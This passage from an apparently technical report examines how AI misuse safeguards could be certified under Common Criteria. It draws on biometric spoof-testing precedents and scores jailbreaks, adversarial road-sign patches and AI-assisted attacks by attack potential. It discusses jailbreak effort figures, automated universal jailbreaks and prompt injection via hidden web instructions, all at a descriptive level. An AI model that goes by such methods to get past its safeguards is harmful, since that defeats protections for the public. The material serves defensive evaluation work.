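Government testing supports a similar conclusion. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart differed by a factor of 40. Computer Weekly reported that the time the institute's red team needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. But the red team still gets past safeguards, and in May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that it had obtained hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours.

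An effort rating can also go out of date even if the product doesn't change. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Such a technique may let a computer do work that once took an expert many hours.

### A draft requirement

The evidence favours a requirement based on effort, with limits on the ways to game it. In the standard's style, an extended component might read:

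> Testers with [assignment: skill and access] who spend [assignment: hours] in total shall not find a method that obtains harmful answers to more than [assignment: number] of [assignment: number] undisclosed questions about [assignment: domain]. An answer is harmful if it meets at least [assignment: share] of the marking criteria that the same model meets without safeguards. The service shall refuse no more than [assignment: rate] of ordinary messages.

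An evaluator could refute this claim by finding such a method or too many refusals. A pass would mean only that these testers did not succeed within the stated effort, but a buyer would know what that effort was.

The verdict would depend heavily on who fills in the blanks in the requirement. Anthropic's production version received an estimated 1,736 hours of testing. It would fail with a limit of five questions out of eight, because one participant found a method that exceeded that limit, but it would pass with a limit of seven. The hours are just as easy to present selectively. A developer could advertise 1,736 hours without a universal jailbreak, and a critic could reply just as accurately that one participant made a high-risk break in 30 hours.

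A protection profile could set the same numbers for everyone, but whoever writes it would have to decide how much testing is reasonable to require. At 40 hours a week, 1,736 hours is about 43 weeks of one person's work, while the laboratory that evaluated Huawei's MindSpore spent six weeks on testing.

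## Certified biometric products as a precedent for learned components

Governments, laboratories and vendors have already agreed on numbers of this kind for fingerprint and face readers. A biometric reader makes a statistical decision, often with learned software, and nobody can list every finger or face it will accept. It is probably the closest to a misuse classifier of any product evaluated under Common Criteria.

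When a person enrols, a biometric reader captures a sample such as a fingerprint, extracts features from it and stores them as a template. Later it compares a new sample with the template and accepts the person if the two are similar enough. A false match occurs when the reader accepts a stranger who tries their own finger, and a false non-match occurs when it rejects the rightful user. In a presentation attack, someone presents a fake to the sensor, such as a silicone finger, a photograph of a face or a recording of a voice.

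A developer can make a biometric system accept fewer fakes by letting it reject more genuine users, or the reverse. The testing standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 (ISO/IEC, 2024) gives an example in which a strict similarity threshold rejects every fake but also 65% of genuine users, while a looser threshold rejects only 1% of genuine users but accepts 41% of fakes. Testers must therefore also report the sum of the two rates, which is 65% in the first case and 42% in the second.

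### The limits in the biometric module

BIO-iTC, the Common Criteria community for biometrics, maintains a module that developers can add to the protection profile for mobile devices. The module covers eyes, faces, fingerprints and veins, but not voices. The limits below are from its January 2026 draft, *collaborative PP-Module for Biometric enrolment and verification* (BIO-iTC, 2026).

| Measure | What it counts | Highest rate allowed |
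|---|---|---|
| False match rate | Strangers' attempts, made without any trickery, that the reader accepts | 0.01% |
| False non-match rate | Genuine users' attempts that the reader rejects | 5% |
| Impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) | Attacks with one type of fake that the whole system accepts | 15% at the first level of spoof protection, 7% at higher levels |

For the first two measures, the developer must show that the upper end of a confidence interval stays within the limit. The developer chooses the confidence level, which must be at least 80%. A developer may also select "no PAD" (no presentation attack detection), in which case the evaluation does not test the product against fakes.

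The false match and false non-match rates count single attempts. A developer can instead claim a false accept rate and a false reject rate. These have the same limits but count transactions, which are whole sequences of attempts. This choice also determines how the laboratory counts attacks with fakes. Suppose a phone allows five tries before it locks and accepts fakes at a rate of 15%. If that rate applies to each try, and the tries are independent, an attacker gets in about 56% of the time. If it applies to the whole sequence, the attacker gets in 15% of the time. Anyone setting a limit on jailbreaks would likewise need to specify whether it counts messages or whole conversations.

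ISO/IEC 30107-3 has two further measures for testing the fake detector separately from the matching software. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks with one type of fake that the detector takes for genuine. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine presentations that it takes for attacks. To describe resistance to attackers of a given ability, the standard recommends using the highest APCER among the types of fake within their means:

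APCER at attack potential *AP* = max(APCER of each type of fake that needs *AP* or less)

If a detector catches every example of four types of fake but misses 20% of the fifth, its average error rate is 4%, but its reported rate is 20%. The standard uses the maximum on the assumption that an attacker will choose the fake most likely to work.

### How laboratories test the claims

Under the Common Criteria supporting document for the module's 2022 version, evaluators rely solely on the developer's test report for the false match rate, after checking the report's method and completeness. The reason given is that the reader is used only to unlock a device that also limits the number of failed attempts. Payments and online banking are outside the module's scope.

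The document gives an example of a fingerprint reader that allows five tries. To claim a false accept rate of at most 0.01% with 95% confidence, the developer needs 30,000 impostor transactions without a false acceptance, by the same rule of three that applies to harmful requests. The developer can get these from 174 volunteers by comparing each person's samples with everyone else's templates, since 174 × 173 = 30,102. These comparisons are not fully independent, because each person appears in many of them, but the document allows this despite the loss of statistical precision. Each volunteer also makes one genuine transaction, and up to five of these 174 transactions may fail if the developer claims a 5% false reject rate with 80% confidence.

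For fakes, evaluators do their own testing. Two laboratories that invented their own fakes might reach different verdicts on the same phone, so BIO-iTC maintains shared "toolboxes" of recipes. Each recipe specifies the materials, how to make the fake and how to present it to the sensor. The October 2024 instructions from BIO-iTC describe this procedure:

1. Three people enrol and check that the reader recognises them.
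2. The evaluator follows the recipes to make three fakes from each person, nine in total.
3. The evaluator presents each fake ten times. The reader passes on that fake if it accepts it no more than once.
4. If the reader accepts a fake twice, the evaluator presents it ten more times. A third acceptance fails the product.
5. If the product passes, the evaluator has up to a week to refine the most promising fakes and present them as often as time allows. The product fails if a fake reproducibly exceeds the permitted acceptance rate.

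The scripted part of this test uses small samples. If presentations are independent, a fake that works 15% of the time has about a 60% chance of going undetected in steps 3 and 4, and one that works 30% of the time has a 16% chance. But if all nine fakes worked 15% of the time, the product would fail about 99% of the time. So the scripted test is good at finding a reader that is weak against many fakes, but it could easily miss one good fake. The evaluator has a chance to find that fake during the week of freer testing.

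ISO/IEC uses the term "golden fake" for an artefact that repeatedly gets past a product that did well in the scripted tests. As a basic rule, one repeatable attack within the assumed attacker's ability is enough for a product to fail a Common Criteria evaluation. The BIO-iTC module is more lenient, since a product fails only if a fake succeeds more often than the stated limit.

Much of this approach comes from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, which wrote two protection profiles for fingerprint spoof detection. Both profiles require a product to detect fakes, record security events, protect leftover data and control who manages its security functions. The agency's guidance for evaluators became the basis of ISO/IEC 19989, the standard for evaluating biometric systems under Common Criteria. Its first part, ISO/IEC's *Information security — Criteria and methodology for security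 evaluation of biometric systems* (2020), adds extended functional components and evaluator tasks for recognition errors and fakes.

### Deepfakes and injected images

A deepfake is a synthetic image, video or recording of a real person. An attacker can play one on a screen in front of a camera, which is a presentation attack. In an injection attack, the attacker instead feeds the deepfake into the software as if it had come from the camera.

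Adding deepfakes to existing presentation tests was fairly simple. The FIDO Alliance, an industry association that certifies login products, did so in August 2023, according to the revision history in its *Biometrics Requirements* (2025). Its certification programme is separate from Common Criteria but has also used acceptance limits of 15% and 7%.

Injection attacks needed a new standard because ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers only attacks at the capture device, according to its scope statement in *Information technology biometric presentation attack detection testing and reporting*, published by the British standards body BSI. In April 2025, a joint working group of security and biometrics experts produced the first working draft of ISO/IEC 25456, a standard on detecting injected data, and ISO/IEC (2025) circulated the draft for comment until June.

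BIO-iTC has focused on stronger presentation attacks. Its *Proposed Draft of the Biometric iTC PP-Module & Supporting Document v2.1 Overview* (2026) announces a revised table for rating attacks and new modules for deeper vulnerability testing.

The existing module gives phones some protection against injection. It requires the path from the sensor to the protected processing area to be isolated from the main operating system, which is an ordinary design requirement. This approach depends on the phone maker controlling the sensor. A bank that checks a customer's face over the internet does not control the customer's camera.

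An AI service could have a similar gap. A laboratory might test a misuse classifier thoroughly on typed messages while the service passed uploaded files to the model unscreened. Adding more jailbreaks to the test set would not reveal this, because the files never reach the classifier. The security target would also need to require that every route to the model go through the classifier, which an evaluator could test in the usual way.

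### What carries over to language models

The biometric precedent weakens Patel's objection that nobody can write a testable requirement for a learned function. The module does not require a detailed description of how a reader recognises fakes, so the laboratory can test a learned detector and a hand-written one in the same way. Like the draft requirement for learned safeguards, the module limits the rates of both wrongful acceptance and wrongful rejection.

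Maintained attack sets would also be useful. BIO-iTC updates each toolbox separately from the module, so it can add a new type of fake without rewriting the requirements. An evaluation normally uses the toolbox version that is current when it starts. The security target must name that version, so a buyer can find out which attacks the laboratory tried.

A jailbreak collection would probably need a secret portion and more frequent updates than the biometric toolboxes. The toolboxes are public, so phone makers can practise with the recipes, but the evaluator still has to make new fakes from people the developer has not seen. A published collection of jailbreak prompts would lack that safeguard.

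Minimum sample sizes transfer less well to AI systems. A laboratory could combine 174 harmful requests with 173 ways of disguising them and get the same 30,102 trials. However, a universal jailbreak among the disguises would work on most of the requests, so the number of independent disguises would better indicate the strength of the evidence than the number of trials.

### Where the analogy breaks down

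A fingerprint reader accepts one narrow type of input, and a successful fake must resemble the finger of an enrolled person. A language model accepts text on any subject in many languages, often over several messages. ISO/IEC 30107-3 warns that test results provide no information about attacks the laboratory did not try. This limitation is more serious for language models because they can be attacked in many more ways.

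The evaluator of a fingerprint reader also knows the right answer in each trial, having made the fake or enrolled the user. For a misuse classifier, someone must decide whether a question about a pathogen comes from an ordinary student or a weapons project, and the same words could come from either. Biometrics has a mild version of this problem. ISO/IEC notes that a vendor might define a proper presentation as one made with clean fingers, although real users' fingers are often not perfectly clean. Similarly, a chat company could make its classifier look less intrusive by testing it on cooking questions but not on biology students' questions.

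A biometric reader outputs either acceptance or rejection. A misuse classifier that only allows or blocks messages also has two possible outputs, so the precedent suits a classifier better than a whole language model. If the model's own refusals are part of the claim, the laboratory must also judge whether a partial or evasive answer gives useful help.

Attackers can reuse jailbreaks much more easily than fake fingers. A typical fake finger imitates one person and wears out, whereas anyone can copy a jailbreak for free. The nearest biometric equivalent is a "wolf artefact", which an attacker designs to match people in general.

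### A biometric-style test of a misuse classifier

Suppose the chat company adapts the biometric module for its misuse classifier. A stranger's attempt corresponds to a plainly worded harmful request, a genuine user's attempt to an ordinary message, and a fake to a jailbreak. The company can keep this structure but would have to replace the limits.

A 5% false rejection rate is tolerable on a phone because the user can try again or enter a PIN. A classifier that blocked 5% of ordinary messages would be a poor product, and Anthropic's production version flagged only 0.05% of queries in its trial. The 15% limit on accepted fakes is too loose for weapons requests, since an attacker making ten independent attempts would have about an 80% chance of succeeding at least once. An outsider also could not reasonably leave the false match test to the developer, since the biometric document allows this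 only because readers covered by the module do not protect sensitive services.

Whether the production classifier passes could also depend on the pass rule. Attacks in Anthropic's bounty programme had a very low average success rate, but a participant found one high-risk method, and that could be enough to fail the product under the rule against repeatable attacks.

Yet a biometric-style penetration test would probably have missed it. At the bounty programme's rate of one break per 1,736 hours, a tester working for 40 hours would have about a 2% chance of finding one. A laboratory with better testers might do much better. The break should count against the product if that participant's skill, access and time were within the attack potential that the classifier was claimed to resist.

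## Rating the attacker's effort in attacks on machine learning

Common Criteria evaluators estimate how much effort an attack takes and express it as a points score, called the attack potential. A product fails if an attack works and the attack's score is within the range the product is supposed to resist.

Evaluators use the score in vulnerability analysis, where they look for possible weaknesses, work out whether an attacker of the assumed ability could use them to violate a functional requirement, and test the plausible attacks. Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) has five levels of this analysis, AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5. At the lowest level, evaluators only search public sources for known weaknesses and test them. At the highest two, they examine all the design evidence following a plan they set in advance.

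A product can pass with a known weakness if exploiting it would take more than the assumed attacker can manage. Such a weakness is called a residual vulnerability. This rule suits AI safeguards better than a requirement that there be no exploitable weaknesses at all, which every current model would probably fail under skilled testing.

### How the points work

The evaluator scores an attack on five factors and adds up the points. A "sample" below is one copy of the product.

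| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 for a day or less, 1 for up to a week, 2 for up to a fortnight, 4 for up to a month and 7 for up to two; then 10, 13, 15 and 17 for limits of three, four, five and six months; 19 for anything longer |
| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; experts in several distinct fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public 0; restricted (shared under a non-disclosure agreement) 3; sensitive (limited to certain teams) 7; critical (known to a few individuals) 11 |
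| Window of opportunity | Unlimited access 0; easy (less than a day and fewer than 10 samples) 1; moderate (less than a month and fewer than 100 samples) 4; difficult (at least a month or 100 samples) 10; none (the attack is impossible) |
| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; several kinds of bespoke equipment 9 |

The total puts the attack in one of five bands:

| Total | Attack potential needed | Levels the product fails if the attack works |
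|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5 |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | AVA_VAN.3 to AVA_VAN.5 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.4 and AVA_VAN.5 |
| 20–24 | High | AVA_VAN.5 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | None |

If a developer claims AVA_VAN.5 and a single attack worth 21 points works, the product fails, however many other attacks it withstood. The top band has no upper limit, so the table does not distinguish a well-funded criminal group from a state.

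Common Criteria states that these values are "not mathematically proven" and that some technologies may need different ones. Evaluators may choose a value between two steps, and they often estimate the effort instead of carrying out the whole attack. The annex containing the table was only informative in the 2022 edition, but ISO (2026) lists the vulnerability annex as normative, meaning binding, in the May 2026 edition.

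### Scoring a sticker on a road sign

An adversarial patch is a printed pattern that makes an image recogniser misclassify whatever it is attached to. *Attack Tree Analysis for Adversarial Evasion Attacks* (Yamaguchi, 2023) analyses an attack that uses stickers printed with such a pattern on a stop sign to fool a car's sign recogniser. The attacker collects information about the model, generates the pattern and attaches the stickers. The method needs white-box access, meaning the attacker can read the model's internal values. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and see the outputs.

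The illustrative scores below are for an attacker who is proficient in machine learning, adapts published research code, and needs a few weeks to make the pattern work on a real sign.

| Factor | The model is public | The attacker has a leaked copy of a secret model | The attacker trains a substitute for a secret model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to one month: 4 | Up to one month: 4 | Up to two months: 7 |
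| Expertise | Proficient: 3 | Proficient: 3 | Proficient: 3 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public: 0 | Critical: 11 | Public: 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Easy: 1 | Easy: 1 | Easy: 1 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
| **Total** | **8, Basic** | **19, Moderate** | **11, Enhanced-Basic** |

A developer who keeps the model secret may not get the 19 points, because research that Yamaguchi cites suggests that patterns made on a substitute model usually fool the original too. If that works here, the evaluator has to rate the easier attack, so secrecy adds three points instead of eleven and the product passes only the two lowest levels.

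The table also does not account for how often the attack works. A patch might fool the recogniser in most video frames on a sunny day but in hardly any when it rains. Yamaguchi measures the error rate that a method causes and multiplies it by a separate value, between 0 and 1, for how readily attackers can use the method. Under Common Criteria, the evaluator would first have to decide what success rate counts as violating the requirement, and then score the effort needed to reach it.

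### Scoring a jailbreak from the hours it took

AI developers usually report how much effort a jailbreak took but keep the method secret. For example, the one high-risk break of Anthropic's production classifiers took its finder about 30 of the 1,736 hours that participants spent in total.

An evaluator cannot tell the participant's skill or equipment from these hours and would have to make assumptions about both. The scores below assume an expert with an ordinary computer and no inside knowledge. They also assume that the service is monitored for misuse, so days of repeated attempts carry some risk of detection.

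| Factor | Effort of the successful participant | Effort of the whole programme |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 30 hours, within a week: 1 | 1,736 hours, about ten months of full-time work: 19 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Expert: 6 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Several days of access: 4 | Many months of access: 10 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
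| **Total** | **11, Enhanced-Basic** | **35, Beyond High** |

The same break would fail the product at AVA_VAN.3 under the reading that gives the lower score, but at no level under the other. The lower score is closer to the text of the methodology, which counts the time an attacker takes to find a weakness, develop the attack and carry it out, and uses the worst case. However, the other participants together spent some 1,700 hours without a comparable success, and nobody knows in advance who will succeed in 30 hours. The basic calculation in Common Criteria does not include whether an attack relies on unlikely chance, but evaluators can cite this as a reason for a different rating.

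Publishing a working jailbreak lowers its score to zero, because a layman can then copy it within minutes. GlobalPlatform's *Attack Experts WG for CSVF* (2026) explains that the general table adds the effort of finding an attack to the effort of carrying it out, whereas smartcard evaluators use different values and rate the two phases separately. Separate ratings would suit jailbreaks, which are hard to find but easy to repeat.

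### Where the factors fit badly

Attacks on AI models often need resources that the general table does not list. *Known Attacks and Their Impacts on AI Systems* (2026), a catalogue from Japan's AI Safety Institute, sorts attacks into twelve types and gives the capabilities each one assumes. For getting past a language model's safeguards, these range from typing a message to sending large numbers of queries, reading the model's internal information, or using a function that trains the model further. The catalogue gives no figures for the effort involved.

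An evaluator can convert a number of queries into elapsed time, but the result depends on the service's quota. Suppose an attack needs 10,000 messages. Without a quota, a script could send them in a day, which adds no points. With a limit of 100 messages a day, one account would need 100 days, which adds 13 points, while ten accounts would need ten days, which adds 2. The evaluator therefore cannot score the attack without knowing the quota and how easily one person can open several accounts.

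**Computing time.** Common Criteria gives hundreds of PCs linked over the internet as an example of specialised equipment. Attackers can now rent similar computing power by the hour, so it may count as standard. The table has no separate line for cost, although very expensive equipment can count as bespoke. By Timm and colleagues' figures, finding a universal jailbreak by random search would cost more than 240 times as much for the two most resistant models as for Grok 4.5. If an attacker ran the searches in parallel from ordinary rented computers, the cheaper and more expensive attacks could still get the same score.

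**White-box access.** The knowledge factor mainly concerns how closely design information is held. A white-box attacker needs the model file but may know nothing about how the developer built it. Classing a secret model file as critical knowledge adds 11 points whether the thief bribed an employee or found an unprotected backup. Treating stolen weights only as an aid to jailbreaking a chat service also makes little sense, because the thief can run the model without the service's classifiers.

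*RMF* (2024), which describes a risk measurement framework for machine learning in autonomous vehicles, found no single value that could represent the attacker's effort. It instead uses four values, which users have to interpret individually. Separate values would preserve more information than a total, but a certification scheme would still have to turn them into a pass or a fail.

### The ISO/IEC 25959 project

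An evaluator must also find out which attacks to score. *ISO/IEC NP 25959 Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection*, a proposal for a new standard listed by BSI, the British standards body, argues that this search has become unmanageable for image recognisers. It counts about 2,750 papers from 2022 to 2024 with "adversarial attacks" in the title, against 57 with "buffer overflow", a common type of software flaw. Another 613 titles contain "poisoning attacks" and 568 contain "deep learning privacy".

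At 15 minutes each, the 2,750 papers alone would take about 17 weeks to read full-time, nearly three times as long as all the testing of MindSpore took.

The counts probably overstate the difference between the two fields. Evaluators can look for buffer overflows by product in databases of known vulnerabilities, so they have much less need to find them in research papers. Many of the machine learning papers will also be variations on the same few methods. Under Common Criteria, security bulletins and mailing lists are enough at AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2, and evaluators do not need to know specific conference papers or university theses. They must search the research literature from AVA_VAN.3 upward.

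An evaluator who relied on bulletins could miss most of the relevant information. Yamaguchi found no shared catalogue of adversarial examples comparable to the public list of software vulnerabilities and had to extract the details of each method from papers.

The project's remedy is to filter papers by attack potential, so that a laboratory can ignore attacks beyond the level it is testing. According to BSI, the general table cannot do this without changes or extra guidance because it contains nothing specific to deep learning. Its four levels also do not match the three assurance levels, basic, substantial and high, in the EU's Cybersecurity Act. The new table would keep the five factors but express them in terms that machine learning researchers report:

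- whether the attack is black-box or white-box
- how much computing time it needs on graphics processors
- the minimum number of queries
- how noticeable the altered input is to a person.

The proposal illustrates the result with three products. For a personal image app with little at stake, the laboratory would consider black-box attacks by someone who knows little about deep learning, but skip attacks that require training a model to produce the patch. For an automated cashier, it would focus on physical attacks that researchers have demonstrated, such as a patch that makes an expensive item register as a cheap one. For a self-driving car, it would assume that the attacker knows the training data, the model and its defences, and would try to make promising digital attacks work under real lighting and camera angles.

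This filter has two weaknesses. Somebody has to read enough of each paper to score it, so the filter saves reading only if the scores are shared. BSI suggests that researchers could publish the factor values, though they would have an incentive to make their attacks look easy and therefore serious. The filter may also discard attacks that become easy after publication. For example, training a model to produce a patch takes skill, but anyone can print a patch that somebody else has posted.

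The idea came from talks at the International Common Criteria Conference in 2024 and 2025 and from exploratory work on AI by ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3, the group that maintains the standard. Eight national standards bodies supported the project, and eight editors from China, South Korea, Japan and the United States lead it, according to ICCC's *Evaluation of AI-Based Technology* (2026). One of the editors is Naruki Kai of Japan's IPA (ICCC, 2026).

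The project began on 18 September 2025, and ISO/IEC has a working draft. ISO lists the project at stage 20.60, in the preparatory phase, so it must still pass through a committee draft, a draft international standard and final approval.

The official scope is still image recognition, although it allows use in other fields. According to the October 2026 talk, the editors were developing realistic attack scenarios and wanted to address threats to large language models and AI agents. Some of the adapted factors would transfer easily, since jailbreaks also need queries and computing time. Others would not. For example, how noticeable the input is would be a poor measure of effort, because a jailbreak can work even if a person would notice it. Later projects mentioned at ICCC may validate the scores on a model product, so the editors have yet to show that the table predicts how hard attacks are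 in practice.

### How AI assistance changes the score

Two of the five factors, time and expertise, measure human work that an AI model may be able to do. If it does that work, a flaw may drop into a lower band even though nobody has changed the product. For example, the jailbreak scored above could get a lower rating if an automated tool could find it within a day and the tool's operator needed to be proficient but not an expert.

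| Factor | Expert working by hand | Operator with a restricted AI tool | Operator with a freely available AI tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Within a week: 1 | Within a day: 0 | Within a day: 0 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Proficient: 3 | Proficient: 3 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public: 0 | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Moderate: 4 | Easy: 1 | Easy: 1 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Bespoke: 7 | Standard: 0 |
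| **Total** | **11, Enhanced-Basic** | **11, Enhanced-Basic** | **4, Basic** |

The score falls when the tool becomes freely available, and a safeguard that passed at AVA_VAN.2 would then fail. While its makers control who can get it, the tool adds as many points as it removes, because Common Criteria classes such equipment as bespoke. According to the existing methodology, free attack tools can let people with little expertise do what once took an expert.

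Researchers disagree about whether an attacker's expertise should still count. The TechRadar opinion article *AI tools have made vulnerability exploitation faster and easier* argues that risk scores should reflect how quickly attackers could act instead of how skilled they must be. On this view, the 6 points for an expert are obsolete wherever a model can supply the expertise.

In *AI is changing security testing, but not all vulnerabilities are created equal*, Poschmann, an executive at the security company PQShield, describes a more uneven effect. Poschmann considers AI particularly powerful for finding common software weaknesses, because it can search large amounts of code and recognise known patterns. An evaluator who agreed would reduce the points for a familiar bug in an inference server, but perhaps not for an unusual hardware attack.

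The evidence on jailbreaks supports some reduction. Timm and colleagues' random search did not need an expert to design each attack, and the AI Security Institute's automated technique works even against the best-defended systems. For conventional software, two officials of Italy's cybersecurity agency warn in an ICCC talk, *A New Way (Undiscovered) to Evaluate, Certify and Maintain Products* (2026), that attackers use AI to compare a patched program with the vulnerable version within minutes. If that comparison used to take an expert a month, the time factor falls by 4 points, enough to move any Enhanced-Basic attack into the Basic band. However, the talk's abstract does not report an experiment or cover the remaining work of turning the difference into a reliable attack.

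AI assistance has little effect on the points for some other factors. A model cannot easily supply a secret that only a few employees know, or give an attacker physical access to a guarded server. A product whose score depends on those factors should keep its rating longer than one whose score depends on the attacker's skill. Certification reports could show which factors a score depends on by listing the points for each.

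Laboratories can use AI too, to search for weaknesses and to sort through research papers. ICCC's *Real-World Applications of AI in Common Criteria (for Labs and Vendors)* (2026), a talk by a German laboratory, promises examples of success and failure, and stresses that evaluation work has to be reproducible. An evaluator who finds a flaw with a model's help should therefore record the model, its version and how long the search took. These details also help to show what an attacker with the same tool could do.

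### Comparable verdicts or false precision

Small disagreements between evaluators can change a verdict. Suppose one laboratory rates the attacker as proficient and the window of opportunity as easy, while another chooses expert and moderate, one step higher on each factor. Their totals differ by six points. The three middle bands are only four, six and five points wide, so the two totals cannot both fall in the same middle band.

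Other generic scoring systems have also struggled with attacks on language models. *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (Mansour Bahar and Wazan, 2024) applied four common systems to 56 attacks, eight from each of seven types. The scores varied little, and systems with more general factors separated the attacks better. But three language models produced the scores, with human review, and averaging and rounding their answers may have removed some of the variation. The systems also rate a vulnerability's severity more than the attacker's effort, so the result is only indirect evidence about the Common Criteria table.

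The argument for using the table is that the alternatives are vaguer. A claim that a system resists attacks rated up to 13 points can be shown to be wrong, while a claim that it "resists sophisticated attackers" is too vague to test. Evaluators who use the table also have to state their assumptions, so a reviewer can see when two laboratories disagree about the attacker's expertise and ask them why. Shared examples should help laboratories agree. IPA's *Vulnerability Assessment Guide* provides some for conventional products, with concrete attack scenarios and calculated scores.

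AI evaluators do not yet have an agreed set of this kind, so a total such as 11 is best treated as a summary of five rough judgements. Before fixing any values, ISO/IEC 25959's editors could test how rough these judgements are by having several laboratories independently score the same 20 attack descriptions and counting how often they choose the same band. If the laboratories often disagreed about jailbreaks but agreed about adversarial patches, the editors would have good reason to finish the image recognition table first and leave language models to a separate one.

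## Protection profiles and baseline security requirements for AI

Even if every laboratory scored attacks the same way, a developer could still choose which attacks its security target covers. A protection profile removes much of that choice. Some members of the Common Criteria community have begun to propose profiles and methods for AI. Other standards bodies have written baselines, which are lists of minimum security measures for organisations that build or run AI systems.

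### What a profile contains

A profile that a laboratory can apply without further negotiation has six parts:

1. Threats.
2. Assumptions about the operational environment.
3. Objectives, which divide the job of countering the threats between the product and its environment.
4. Functional and assurance requirements.
5. Evaluation activities, which are the checks the laboratory performs for each requirement.
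6. A conformance rule: exact, strict or demonstrable.

A protection profile has to link its first four parts. If a threat has no objective to counter it, the profile has a gap, and a requirement that serves no objective costs money without reducing any stated risk.

A profile can omit its own evaluation activities and rely on the general methodology, but this works poorly for specialised products. ND iTC, the community for network devices, considers more specific activities important for efficient and effective evaluation. Publishing them also shows developers and users what the laboratory tests and how deeply. ISO/IEC devotes a part of the 2026 standard to writing evaluation methods and activities.

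### Ordinary penetration tests on AI assets

The French laboratory CLR Labs has developed a modular protection profile for machine-learning systems. Ilyes Azouani, who directs the lab's AI testing, was due to present it in Rome on 1 October 2026. According to the talk's abstract, ICCC's *Agnostic AI Protection Profile in the Era of the EU AI Act* (2026), the profile is "agnostic", meaning not limited to one kind of AI system. CLR Labs argues that the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, focuses largely on developers' quality management but also has technical aspects that standards must cover.

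CLR Labs observes that AI security evaluations usually concentrate on exploiting the model itself. Its own approach uses vulnerability analysis and traditional penetration testing, focusing on AI-specific assets. It takes its list of assets from *prEN 18282*, a draft European standard that reached public enquiry in May 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC.

A tester working this way on the chat service might try to download the weights with a stolen staff password, alter the training data for the next version, or raise the score at which a classifier blocks a message. Laboratories already have the skills for such tests, and the general table for attack potential fits these tests reasonably well.

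CLR Labs' approach is more promising for protecting weights than for learned safeguards, because someone who jailbreaks the model through the chat window steals no file and changes no setting. Unless the model's behaviour counts as an asset and a requirement states what the model must refuse, the service could pass the evaluation and still give advice on weapons. Similarly, an image recogniser could pass and still misread a stop sign with stickers on it.

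### Keeping the language model outside the security functions

Seth Nielson, head of the American company Crimson Vista, proposes another way to avoid certifying a model's behaviour, summarised in ICCC's *Strategies for CC Compliance for Systems with LLMs* (2026). In his view, Common Criteria rests on determinism, the principle that a given input produces a predictable and repeatable output. A large language model can give different outputs for the same input, which makes it hard to meet the usual requirements for design evidence and testing.

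For the long term, Nielson proposes writing packages of functional requirements that set limits on probabilistic outputs and including them in protection profiles. For immediate use, Nielson suggests an EAL2 evaluation in which the language model is isolated and excluded from the product's security functions, and deterministic components called mediators enforce the security rules.

In the chat service, a mediator could check every tool call against the user's permissions. Hidden instructions in a web page might cause the model to request a forbidden tool, but the mediator would block the call. The laboratory could test the mediator while assuming that the model might request any tool call.

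Nielson's point about determinism seems too strong, because the biometric module already allows readers to make errors up to a maximum rate. The mediator is still a practical way to limit a model's actions, but it is much less useful for limiting its answers, since a fixed rule cannot reliably distinguish a dangerous chemistry answer from a harmless one. A learned classifier might do better, but then the laboratory would have to evaluate the classifier.

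### The French and Italian agencies

ANSSI's working group takes a more general approach. Its methods cover products that contain an AI model, and ICCC describes them as independent of any particular use or evaluation level. Julie Chuzel of ANSSI and Renaud Squelard of Serma Safety & Security were listed as speakers for the group's proposal in Rome. The group now wants international approval for its methods. A French certificate is less useful to an exporter if other countries reject the method behind it.

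ANSSI's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* justifies new work on AI on the grounds that AI systems can be attacked like other information systems but also have specific vulnerabilities, to which security doctrine must adapt. A generic method mainly supplies the evaluation activities, so someone would still have to choose the threats and requirements for each type of product.

At the conference, officials of Italy's cybersecurity agency, ACN, gave two papers on how AI affects certification. Neither abstract proposes a protection profile. Mirko Malacario expects the roles, processes and activities in certification to evolve and sees no need to replace them, according to ICCC. Gaetano Cavarretta and Massimiliano Orazi are concerned that manufacturers' use of AI in development leads to products so complex that human evaluators struggle to analyse them with the resources of a normal evaluation, according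 to ICCC.

If Cavarretta and Orazi are right, anyone writing an AI profile should be careful about evaluation activities that require a person to read large amounts of design evidence. Tests of observable behaviour would probably become more expensive too, but evaluators could automate many of them.

### ETSI's baseline

ETSI, one of the EU's three recognised standards organisations, adopted EN 304 223 on 8 December 2025. The standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), covers AI systems that organisations intend to deploy, including generative AI, but not those built only for academic research. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards.

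The text originated in the United Kingdom. In *Polish presidency AI workshop*, Scott Cadzow, who chairs the ETSI committee responsible for the text, traces the earlier version, TS 104 223, to a British public consultation on a code of practice. *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, by the British technology trade association techUK, says the standard also builds on guidelines from the British and American cybersecurity agencies. One definition in the European standard still refers to "the voluntary Code".

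The standard groups 13 principles into five phases: design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. The principles contain 72 numbered provisions. Of these, 49 use "shall", which makes them mandatory for anyone claiming conformance, and the other 23 use only "should". Most of the 72 provisions apply to developers, system operators (organisations that deploy or maintain the AI) or data custodians, who control permissions for the data.

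A companion document, TS 104 216, gives guidance on evaluating AI systems against the provisions. It was still in development in January 2026, according to techUK.

### NIST's overlays and Cyber AI Profile

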